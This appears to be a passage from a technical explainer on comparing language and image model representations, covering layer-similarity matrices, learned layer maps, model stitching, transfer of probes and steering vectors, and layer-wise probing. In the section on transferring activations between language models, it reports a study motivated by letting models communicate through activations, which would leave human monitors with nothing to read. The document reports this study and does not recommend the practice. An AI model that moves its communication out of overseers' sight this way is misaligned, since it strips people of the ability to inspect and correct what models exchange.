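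A t-test comparing the cells near the diagonal with the rest gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but the test requires independent cells, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein therefore also cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells and reassembled randomly chosen blocks into 100,000 scrambled matrices. This keeps the resemblance between neighbouring cells but removes the large-scale pattern. The p-value is the share of scrambled matrices with a difference at least as large as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because the claim that *every* pair has a diagonal requires every test to be significant.

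The test is less strict when the two models have very different depths. The band that counts as "near the diagonal" covers a share $(n-m+1)/n$ of the matrix, where $n$ is the number of layers in the deeper model and $m$ the number in the shallower one. This share is 26% for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 81% for the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. In the second case, a significant result means only that early layers of one model and late layers of the other are less similar than the remaining pairs of layers.

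Matching layers are not always at the same relative depth. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, 31% of the way through the model, matches layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 48% of the way through, whereas exact proportionality would pair it with layer 13. Wolfram and Schein say that the best matches are never far from proportional, but they also describe a systematic deviation. Between Llama-3.1-70B and the 32-layer Mistral-7B, early layers correspond almost one to one, many middle layers of the large model correspond to few in the small one, and the late layers all resemble each other. More generally, they find that the first 15 to 20 layers of large and small models tend to match one to one. Layer 15 is 19% of the way through the 80-layer Llama model and 47% of the way through Mistral-7B, so pairing their layers by relative depth could miss the best match by many layers.

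Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model may need a certain number of layers to parse its input, while a small model may be able to compress the more abstract work in its middle layers. They didn't test this.

### Other inputs and instruction tuning

The diagonal depends on the inputs. It also appears with film reviews, but it is weak when one model receives English passages from books and the other receives their German translations. It disappears with 2,048 strings of 100 random characters, although the early and late layers of all the models still match each other. They match because they group strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" is close to others ending in "Uc". The middle layers don't do this, and they differ between models. A high score for one pair of layers therefore doesn't show that they correspond, since many other pairs may score just as high.

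To find out what instruction tuning changes, Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with the version that Google trained further to follow instructions. On web text, the diagonal of the similarity matrix was strong at every depth. On prompts from a test of instruction following, the late layers were much less similar. Late layers may handle the behavior that instruction tuning targets, or Google may have trained only those layers. The matrix shows where the models differ, but not which explanation is correct.

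### Same order, not necessarily same mechanism

A diagonal is good evidence that two models pass through similar arrangements of the inputs in the same order, but it can appear even when the models compute those arrangements differently. The 24 models include Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which has no attention layers and carries information along the text in a fixed-size running state. Its matrices also passed the test that the transformers' matrices passed.

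It also doesn't follow that the models share a series of distinct stages. Suppose two models have the same table of similarities $S$ at the first layer, because both start from the words, and the same table $E$ at the last, because both predict the next token. If each moves gradually from one to the other, its table at relative depth $t$ is

$$K_t = (1-t)\,S + t\,E$$

A diagonal can appear even when the middle layers of two models contain only a mixture of their first and last layers, because layers at equal depth then match perfectly and other pairs match less well. To test for this, one could check whether the middle layers share neighbours that neither the first nor the last layers have.

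Wu and Khosla found the same patterns for syntactic form and logical scope at every relative depth, although the differences between sentence types shrank towards the final layers. A text's neighbours may change completely between layers while the properties on which two models' representations match stay much the same.

### Why one best match can mislead

Every row has a highest score, even in the matrices for random strings, where no correspondence exists. A row's highest score is therefore not enough to show that layer 10 of one model corresponds to layer 20 of another. Picking the maximum also inflates the score, as the section on chance levels explains.

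Adjacent layers are also hard to tell apart, because each block adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it unchanged. *StructLens* (2026) compares layers within a single model using trees built from their representations. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, consecutive layers form "islands" of high similarity, and a nearest-neighbour score gives similar groups. If a layer of another model matches one layer in an island, it will match the others almost as well, and small differences in the data can decide which scores highest. In the invented matrix above, A2 scores 0.39 with B4 and 0.37 with B3, so reporting the whole range of close matches is more accurate than reporting B4 alone.

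### Learning a blend of layers

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each layer correspond to several. Their method, MATCHA, predicts the activations of a target model from those of a source model in two steps. The first blends the source layers. If $x_j$ is the activation vector at source layer $j$, the blend for target layer $\ell$ is

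$$\tilde x_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{\ell j} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_\ell \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The vector $q_\ell$, of length $d$, and the matrix $W_K$ are learned. The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ are positive and sum to one for each target layer, so one can view them as a heat map. They depend on the input because $x_j$ does. In the second step, a small network shared by all layers maps each blend into the target model's activation space. Training adjusts both steps together to minimise the squared error.

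Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on about 1,000 prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 300 new prompts with four measures:

- Recall@1 is the share of predicted activations whose nearest true activation in the target model belongs to the same prompt.
- Precision@1 reverses the search, starting from the true activation and looking for the nearest prediction.
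- Jaccard@5 is the Jaccard measure of shared neighbours, applied to each prompt's five nearest in the source model and its five nearest among the predictions.
- Token Jaccard@5 concerns the next tokens that the activations imply. The main text describes it as the overlap between sets of the five likeliest next tokens, but the appendix defines it as the overlap between neighbours after converting activations into next-token predictions.

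The strongest alternative overall chooses the layers by relative depth and trains the same kind of second step. The table gives its score, then MATCHA's.

| Measure | Equal number of layers | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 0.727 → 0.833 | 0.757 → 0.847 | 0.686 → 0.808 |
| Precision@1 | 0.917 → 0.968 | 0.918 → 0.958 | 0.856 → 0.962 |
| Jaccard@5 | 0.377 → 0.415 | 0.395 → 0.433 | 0.381 → 0.413 |
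| Token Jaccard@5 | 0.447 → 0.455 | 0.411 → 0.422 | 0.435 → 0.449 |

MATCHA retrieves the right prompt clearly more often, but it barely improves the token measure. Sudakov and colleagues call the last two groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger", but they sorted the models by number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as bigger than Qwen2.5-7B, with 28, so the results don't show how the gain depends on parameter count. Recall also improves by 0.106 when both models have the same number of layers, so the benefit isn't only a correction for unequal depth. A blend of layers may contain more information than any one layer.

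The gains are largest between model families. Within a family, matching layers by relative depth can already be very accurate. Its recall@1 was 0.956 from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.642 from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-3B.

The learned weights mostly lie in a band around the diagonal. The band bulges in the middle when the models differ in depth and is less clear for pairs that include Gemma. Sudakov and colleagues argue that the correspondence is inherently many-to-many, because keeping only the source layer with the largest weight for each target layer made every retrieval measure worse. But some loss was inevitable, since training had fitted the second step to blends of layers. The comparison with the relative-depth baseline is better evidence because that baseline learned from single layers.

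They also suggest that the correspondence changes with the input, since two variants with fixed weights did worse. Their results for individual pairs make this less certain. A variant that averaged MATCHA's weights over a set of prompts and then froze them had the best Precision@1 on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 19 for the full method. But it failed badly on others. From Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B, freezing the weights lowered Recall@1 from 0.841 to 0.402.

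### A shared space that works at the last layer

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, tried to bring five models into one common space using rotations alone. Four are small transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B), and the fifth is Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts in ten categories, averaged the activations over each text's tokens, and reduced every model to its 100 largest principal components. They then used generalised Procrustes analysis, which finds a rotation $R_m$ for each model's activation matrix $X_m$ by minimising

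$$\sum_m \|X_m R_m - G\|^2, \qquad G = \frac{1}{5}\sum_m X_m R_m$$

The procedure rotates every model's representations towards their current average $G$, recomputes $G$, and repeats until little changes, so no single model serves as the reference.

At the final layer, a text's position in the shared space computed from one model was closest to the same text's position computed from another in 91% of cases for the first set and 93% for the second. Each match was chosen from 32 held-out texts, so chance is 3%. Separate linear maps for each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. Between 25% and 75% depth, the linear maps did better, with 56% to 67% compared with 26% to 40% for the shared space.

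The middle layers therefore do correspond, but a rotation of their largest components doesn't capture the correspondence. In the four transformers, two components hold 98% to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers, and a rotation, unlike a general linear map, can't rescale them. The distances between texts also agreed less in the middle, with a rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.45, compared with about 0.65 at the end. This seems to contradict Wolfram and Schein's finding that similarity hardly varies with depth. However, they compared only nearest neighbours and matched each layer with its most similar counterpart, whereas Gabriel and colleagues compared all distances between layers at the same relative depth, which understates agreement if the best matches are at different relative depths.

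The space also works less well for some kinds of text at the final layer. Gabriel and colleagues fitted it on ordinary prose, then tested it on new kinds of text in groups of ten. Retrieval succeeded 90% of the time for commands and lists but 30% of the time for mathematical expressions.

Two other results looked strong until Gabriel and colleagues added controls. For the first, they averaged the activations within each category, and the models agreed closely on which categories were similar (correlation 0.914). Much of this agreement came from code and non-English text, whose activations are far from those of the other categories in every model. Without those two categories the correlation was 0.808, but shuffling the category labels still gave 0.627 on average, because even random groups of texts differ in surface features such as word length. The result was only marginally significant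 (p of about 0.048), so they dropped this evidence and compared individual texts instead.

The second result, that a question's position in the shared space predicted whether Pythia would answer it correctly, may only show that the space separated arithmetic from factual questions. In 90% of cases, a question and its nearest neighbour were either both answered correctly or both answered wrongly, compared with 50% by chance, but Pythia had failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Among factual questions alone, the agreement was 83%, compared with 77% by chance, and a second set of factual questions gave almost the same result. Neither difference was significant, but the two sets had only three and five wrong answers, so the tests could have missed a weak effect.

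## Swapping activations between models

A geometric score measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, but not whether one model could use the other's activations. Researchers can test this by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and running the combined model. Two representations are alike in this functional sense if one can replace the other.

### How stitching works

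Call the two networks $f$ and $g$. One keeps the layers of $f$ up to layer $i$, written $f_{\le i}$, and the layers of $g$ after layer $j$, written $g_{>j}$. The neurons on the two sides of the cut don't correspond, so a small map $T$, called the stitching layer, goes between them:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

1. Keep the weights of both networks fixed.
2. Choose a family of simple maps, usually affine ones, $T(a) = Ma + b$. In a transformer, the same map acts on every token.
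3. Fit $T$ on training data.
4. Run $h$ on new data and compare its performance with that of $g$.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the loss of $h$ with the best available $T$, minus the loss of $g$. If the penalty is zero, the layers from $f$ work as well in $g$ as the layers they replaced, and if it is negative, they work better. Other researchers divide the accuracy of $h$ by that of $g$ and call the result relative accuracy. Either number is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8, because it measures how much the swap changes performance.

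The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the answer by itself. Some map is still needed, since without one even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail the test. To check that their maps weren't too powerful, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers. When they instead retrained all the remaining layers of $g$, the test could fail to distinguish a trained front half from a random one.

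There are two common ways to fit $T$. Task loss matching trains it to make $h$ give the right answers. Direct matching trains it without the answers, by minimising the distance between $T(f_{\le i}(x))$ and $g_{\le j}(x)$, the activations that $g$ computes itself. This is the regression behind linear predictivity, except that the predicted activations then go into the rest of $g$.

### Early successes

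Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They called the combined convolutional neural networks "Franken-CNNs". Many of these came close to the original networks' accuracy, according to Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. Stitching at early layers could achieve this even when the first network had been trained on a different task.

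Bansal and colleagues used the method to test two opposing views of training. In the "snowflake" view, every network learns internals incompatible with any other's. In the *Anna Karenina* view, named after the novel's opening line, all successful networks are alike. Their results favoured the second view. Exchanging early layers between image classifiers trained from different random seeds raised error by at most 3 percentage points. Between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them, the increase was at most 5 points. CKA did not show this similarity consistently. It could be as low as 0 between networks trained from different seeds, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 between networks trained with and without labels.

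They also found that early layers from a network with more training data, more training time or greater width improved a weaker network. CKA can't show this because it is symmetric, so it shows only that the two networks differ. CKA also drops if one adds a thousand random, useless coordinates to a representation, whereas a stitching layer can give them a weight of zero.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two ways of fitting the map, task loss matching and direct matching, between copies of a 20-layer ResNet trained from different seeds. Task loss matching gave nearly full accuracy, and its worst result, after the first layer, was 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did well at some layers but lost most of the accuracy at others.

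They then started from the direct match, trained the map further on the task, and tracked CKA between the map's output and the activations that $g$ normally computes. Performance improved while CKA fell. The four-input example shows how this can happen. Halving A's first neuron and doubling its second turns A's activations into B's exactly. Suppose B's later layers separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 by applying a logistic function to B's first neuron. With the exact match, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 and CKA with B is 1. If the map makes the first neuron ten times larger, the loss falls to about 0.00005 and accuracy stays at 100%, but CKA drops to 0.28. The training loss falls as correct answers become more confident, and it has no term that keeps the activations close to those B normally produces.

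Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing and adding a penalty for high CKA. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Ordinary stitches between ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

Conversely, the CKA between a layer's original and rotated activations is 1, but the next layer can't use the rotated activations unless its weights change too. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of networks that learn several tasks in turn, in which CKA remained constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

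### When the map solves the task by itself

The early studies mostly stitched layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried all depths in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10, and for each of the 256 ordered pairs they stitched every block of one network into every block of the other. Accuracy was high whenever the layer supplying the activations was at the same relative depth as the receiving layer or deeper, even if the two were far apart. They had expected high accuracy mainly between layers at matching depths. Most stitches that involved an untrained network failed, so the stitching maps weren't powerful enough to solve the task from arbitrary input.

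Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. A late layer already separates the ten classes, so the map may only need to pass on the class. Alternatively, the map may be "hacking" the receiving network with activations that it would never produce itself but that lead to the right answer. The two explanations overlap, since ten class-specific patterns would hardly resemble the normal activations of an early layer. To test for hacking, the team measured how far the outputs of the task-trained maps were from the expected activations. These outputs were usually farther away than those of directly matched maps, but not by the orders of magnitude that the team had predicted, and the test was inconclusive.

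In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers between copies of a network. They also compared layers within one network, where every layer should be most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

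| Score | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other network | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.8 | 35.3 | 24.2 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 66.4 | 100 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100 | 92.5 | 100 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 34.8 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

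With task loss matching, a transformer layer usually scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This test is strict, because many pairs of layers score close to the maximum and tiny differences decide which ranks first. But Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations outside its normal range. The detector could usually distinguish the outputs of task-trained maps from the layer's real activations, often perfectly. This was true even for some layers stitched to themselves, although training had started from the identity map. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector classified its outputs as normal.

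They therefore recommend direct matching. Ding and colleagues had designed tests that compare a score with differences in probe accuracy. In these tests, the accuracy of directly matched networks had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three image data sets and both designs. The correlations for CKA ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, did well in some cases but showed no significant correlation in one.

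Direct matching fits the map by least squares, which weighs errors by their size and ignores their effect on later layers. A small error in a direction those layers depend on can therefore ruin the stitched network's performance. Direct matching failed at some layers in Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, but these failures are only weak evidence that the representations differ. A failure of task loss matching is stronger evidence, because that method trains the map to make the stitched network perform well. Training may still miss a map that works, however.

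### Testing what the front network ignores

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can be stitched together successfully. To address this, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, check whether differences in the input that don't affect the first network also don't affect the second.

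For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations at the stitch are almost the same as for $x$. The second network may respond very differently to the resulting image $x'$ than to $x$. They fit the map on these artificial images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the second network responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$, the map is about the same as one fitted on the original images. Otherwise, the map learns to turn the front network's activations for $x$ into the second network's response to $x'$, and the stitched network fails.

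In one experiment, the front network was trained on images that each had an added pixel whose colour gave away the class, while the second network had learned from ordinary images. The two still appeared highly similar at deep layers under standard stitching, even with direct matching. In the new test, agreement between the stitched network and the second network fell quickly to chance level. It fell less when the front network differed only in its random seed, or had first been trained without labels.

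The new test also showed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors). The two kinds had been judged similar in earlier stitching work. The resistant networks were the most similar to each other. Since ordinary networks tend to have their own particular blind spots, a low score may partly reflect disagreement about noise-like images that neither network would meet in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to settle which test is right. They studied only image classifiers.

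### Why success in one direction isn't enough

Model C from the earlier example has a single neuron, with activations 2, 2, −2 and −2, so it contains only the information in B's first neuron. If the task is to separate inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, C can replace B and B can replace C. If the task is to identify all four inputs, C can't replace B, because C has the same activation for inputs 1 and 2, and for inputs 3 and 4. The best stitched network would be right half the time, whereas B is always right. B can still replace C without loss, because C's later layers were never right more than half the time.

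Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, turn this into a general account. Usable information is the reduction in prediction loss that a representation allows when the predictor must come from a limited family, such as linear maps. They prove that if the later layers of $g$ are fixed, the usable information about the answer that $g$'s representation has and $f$'s lacks is

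$$\max\Big(0,\ \min_T\ \text{loss}(g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}) - \text{loss}(g)\Big)$$

This is the stitching penalty with negative values set to zero. It measures only what $f$ lacks, so two representations are functionally equivalent only if the penalty is zero in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the two relative accuracies as a practical score. In the example, C and B score 1 on the two-way task and 0.5 on the four-way task.

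Hernandez and colleagues could stitch a late layer into an early position but usually not an early layer into a late one, since a simple map can't compute what the layers in between compute. Their high scores therefore formed a triangle in the grid of layer pairs. Taking the lower of the two directions' scores for each pair would remove most of that triangle and leave mainly the diagonal.

The account also explains why stitching and geometric comparisons give different results. Success on a detailed task guarantees success on any coarser version of it, and the most detailed task is to reconstruct the input. Two representations that can be reconstructed from each other are therefore interchangeable for every task, as long as the permitted maps include the reconstruction. But two representations can be interchangeable for one task and differ in everything the task doesn't require.

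Almudévar and Ortega tested these predictions on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. When each layer could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, stitched accuracy was nearly always above 95% of the original, but it was often that high even when reconstruction was poor. Among fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well the layers could reconstruct each other with only a rotation and a change of scale ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91), while SVCCA tracked this less closely (0.65). These results suggest that a high CKA is decent evidence that two layers are interchangeable, but that a low CKA is only weak evidence that they aren't.

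Requiring success in both directions doesn't solve the problem of abnormal activations. Almudévar and Ortega trained their affine maps on the classification loss, so the maps could succeed in both directions by producing activations that the receiving network would not normally produce. They also did not test transformers or pairs of networks with different designs.

### Transferring activations between language models

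Predicting the next token is a far more detailed task than sorting images into ten classes, so swaps between language models should be less likely to succeed by accident. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested swaps between models that differ in developer, size and design. He wanted to see whether models could communicate through activations instead of text, which would also leave human monitors with nothing to read. He used Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, which process text from left to right, and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, in which every token has access to the whole text.

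He trained a small multilayer network to predict the target model's middle-layer activations from the source model's. He first tested retrieval on 20 new questions, checking whether each predicted vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same question than to its vectors for the other 19. The second test was like activation patching, except that the inserted vector was predicted from another model's activations. He gave the target model the prompt "Answer:", replaced the last token's activation at a middle layer with the predicted vector for a question, and let the model write 25 tokens. He then averaged the target model's activations over the new text and checked which of the 20 questions' vectors was closest to that average. As a control, he inserted the predicted vector for a different question.

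| Source and target | Retrieval | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not run | not run |

Chance is 5% in both tests, and an untrained map retrieved the right question 5% to 15% of the time. Retrieval therefore worked for all three pairs of left-to-right models, but the intervention had a detectable effect for only one pair.

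The evidence for that effect is fragile. It consists of 7 successes in 30 trials, against none in the control (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). The trials used ten questions with three random seeds each, so they aren't all independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, a test that counts each question once would give p = 0.25. Even successful transfers carried little of the question's content. Given the vector for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle, and a question about bicycle wheels led to text about how many legs animals have. The study is a single-author preprint, and Cárdenas Piepereit discloses that AI agents wrote the code, ran the analyses and drafted the text.

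CKA was a poor guide to whether the transfer would succeed. In the middle layers, it did separate Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the pair for which retrieval failed (about 0.01), from the pairs of left-to-right models (0.16 to 0.42). But untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a CKA of about 0.81, far above any trained pair. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. The high value for untrained networks also fits the earlier point that similar inputs alone can produce similar representations. Neighbour overlap was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (about 0.05), as expected. He didn't calculate a correlation between CKA and the intervention's success, and three pairs would be too few for one. He concludes only that similar activations don't reliably predict successful transfer.

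Transfer into Mistral may still be possible despite these failures. He inserted one vector at one position and one layer, in a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and he names the choice of layer and the compression as possible causes. Zhou and colleagues used a rotation to move country names between models. Their task was easier because their models shared a design, the rest of the sentence remained in place, and their criterion for success was more lenient.

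### Transferring a probe or a steering direction

Researchers often want to transfer a single direction, such as a probe's weights or a steering vector, instead of a whole activation vector. A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If an affine map predicts B's activations from A's, $h_B \approx Mh_A + b$, the same map transfers steering vectors from A to B and probes from B to A.

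Adding a steering vector $v$ to A's activations changes the prediction for B by $Mv$, so $Mv$ is the matching steering vector for B. The offset $b$ drops out. A probe for B, with weights $w$ and bias $c$, gives the score

$$w\cdot(Mh_A + b) + c = (M^\top w)\cdot h_A + (w\cdot b + c)$$

which is a probe for A with weights $M^\top w$. Moving a probe from A to B therefore takes a map fitted from B to A.

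In the four-input example, adding (0, 2) to A's activations for input 2 turns them into those for input 1. The exact map from A to B doubles the second neuron, so the vector becomes (0, 4), which has the same effect in B. The best rotation leaves the vector at (0, 2), which points in the right direction but moves input 2 only halfway, to (1, 0). A map trained on the task can get the strength much more wrong. The one that made B's first neuron ten times too large would also make any steering vector along that neuron ten times too strong, even though the stitched network classifies every input correctly.

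A map can fit B's activations well on average and still lose a particular direction. If a property accounts for 1% of the variance in those activations, a map can lose it and still explain 99%. Steering also pushes activations outside the range on which the map was fitted. Anyone moving a direction between models therefore has to test it in the target model, at several strengths and against random vectors of the same length. Testing accuracy on new examples is enough for a transferred probe, which only has to detect the property, but a steering vector works only if the target model's later layers use it.

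## Finding a layer by reading activations

Before using a probe or a steering vector, researchers have to choose a layer for it. The usual first step is to train a separate probe at every layer and compare the results. They run labelled inputs through the model without changing its weights, record the activations $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, and fit a classifier on some of the inputs:

$$\hat y = \text{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

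Researchers train a probe on each layer's activations for some of the inputs, then test it on the rest. Plotting the test accuracy of each layer's probe against depth gives a layer profile. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in anything a probe could memorise. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) probed for relations between pairs of words, such as synonymy, and made sure no word appeared in both the training and test sets.

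### From a curve to a location

Suppose a model has five layers, numbered 0 to 4, and probes for a two-way property have accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The simplest summary is the peak, which is at layer 2. Another is the first layer above a threshold, which is layer 1 for a threshold of 0.55 and layer 2 for 0.75. A third is the centre of mass, the average layer weighted by accuracy $a_\ell$:

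$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell} = \frac{7.6}{3.5} = 2.17$$

Guessing is right half the time, so one can also subtract 0.5 from every accuracy before taking the average. That leaves 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with a centre of mass at 2.6. Dividing the centre of mass by 4, the number of the last layer, gives the relative depth.

| Summary | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above 0.55 | 1 | 0.25 |
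| First layer above 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Peak | 2 | 0.50 |
| Centre of mass | 2.17 | 0.54 |
| Centre of mass above chance | 2.6 | 0.65 |

Depending on the summary used, the same five accuracies place the property anywhere from a quarter to almost two-thirds of the way through the model. Two studies that use different summaries can therefore disagree about the location even if their accuracy curves are identical.

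The uncorrected centre of mass is biased towards the middle, because a flat curve has its centre at 0.5. In the example, chance accounts for 2.5 of the total of 3.5, so the result is mostly an average of layer numbers. Even after subtracting chance, if probes can read a property only at the first and last layers, the centre of mass falls in the middle, where they can't read it. The peak depends on one layer, so it can move a long way when several layers are nearly tied. Diera and Scherp checked for this by resampling their test set many times and measuring how far the peak moved.

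### Mixing weights and the expected layer

An influential early attempt to locate linguistic information let one probe use all the layers at once. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave the probe a weighted sum of the layers,

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $s_\ell$, which are positive and sum to one. They read a large weight as evidence that a layer holds relevant information, and summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$.

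They also measured how much each layer adds to the ones before it. For this, they trained a series of probes, each with access to layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. The gain $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement over the previous probe in the series, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge1} \Delta_\ell}$$

In the example, a probe with access to earlier layers wouldn't lose accuracy after layer 2, so its scores might be 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The gains are then 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0, which give an expected layer of 1.75, or a relative depth of 0.44. This is earlier than the peak because the measure depends on when information becomes available, not how long it lasts.

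In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same broad order: parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). But they placed many tasks in different layers, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the largest weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, then changed the label to an organisation after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

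Unlike the gains, the weights are distorted by differences in the size of the layers' activations. Suppose two layers contain the same information, but the activations at the first are a tenth of the size. For both to contribute equally to the sum, the first needs a weight of 0.91 and the second 0.09. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that the embeddings of XLNet, a model related to BERT, are far smaller than its later activations. They argue that this may explain an earlier finding that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference.

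Gains can also show changes that a single-layer profile hides. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one. At some layers, the single-layer probe got worse while the cumulative probe improved, which suggests that the layer added some information and made other information harder to read. Profiles can also differ within one task, so a single peak for "part of speech" averages over several patterns. Among words that at least one of their probes had mislabelled, pronouns, determiners and other closed classes became easier to identify over about six layers and then stayed that way. Verbs kept getting easier to identify for more layers than nouns did, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

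### When the probe does the work

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task from any representation that preserves the input, even if the answer is not easy to read from that representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's ability to do this with a control task, whose answers are arbitrary. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

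In a control task, each word has to keep the same randomly assigned label every time it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, omits this requirement and describes control tasks simply as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence had its own random label, every probe would perform at chance on new text.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and has two recurrent layers above an embedding layer. At the first recurrent layer, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons had an accuracy of 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on control tags. Reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons lowered the control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed the accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't help.

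Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe's accuracy on real tags was 97.2% at layer 1 and 96.6% at layer 2, but its selectivity was 26.0 at layer 1 and 31.4 at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe there may be using it to guess the tag. They claim that accuracy alone can't show which layer represents parts of speech better, not that layer 2 does.

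One objection is that control accuracy can depend partly on the representation, because the random tags depend on word identity, which the representation contains. Selectivity therefore penalises a layer for keeping word identity easy to read, even if its information about parts of speech is no worse. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with prompts to the model itself and reports 74.5% accuracy for this method on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicate the opposite.

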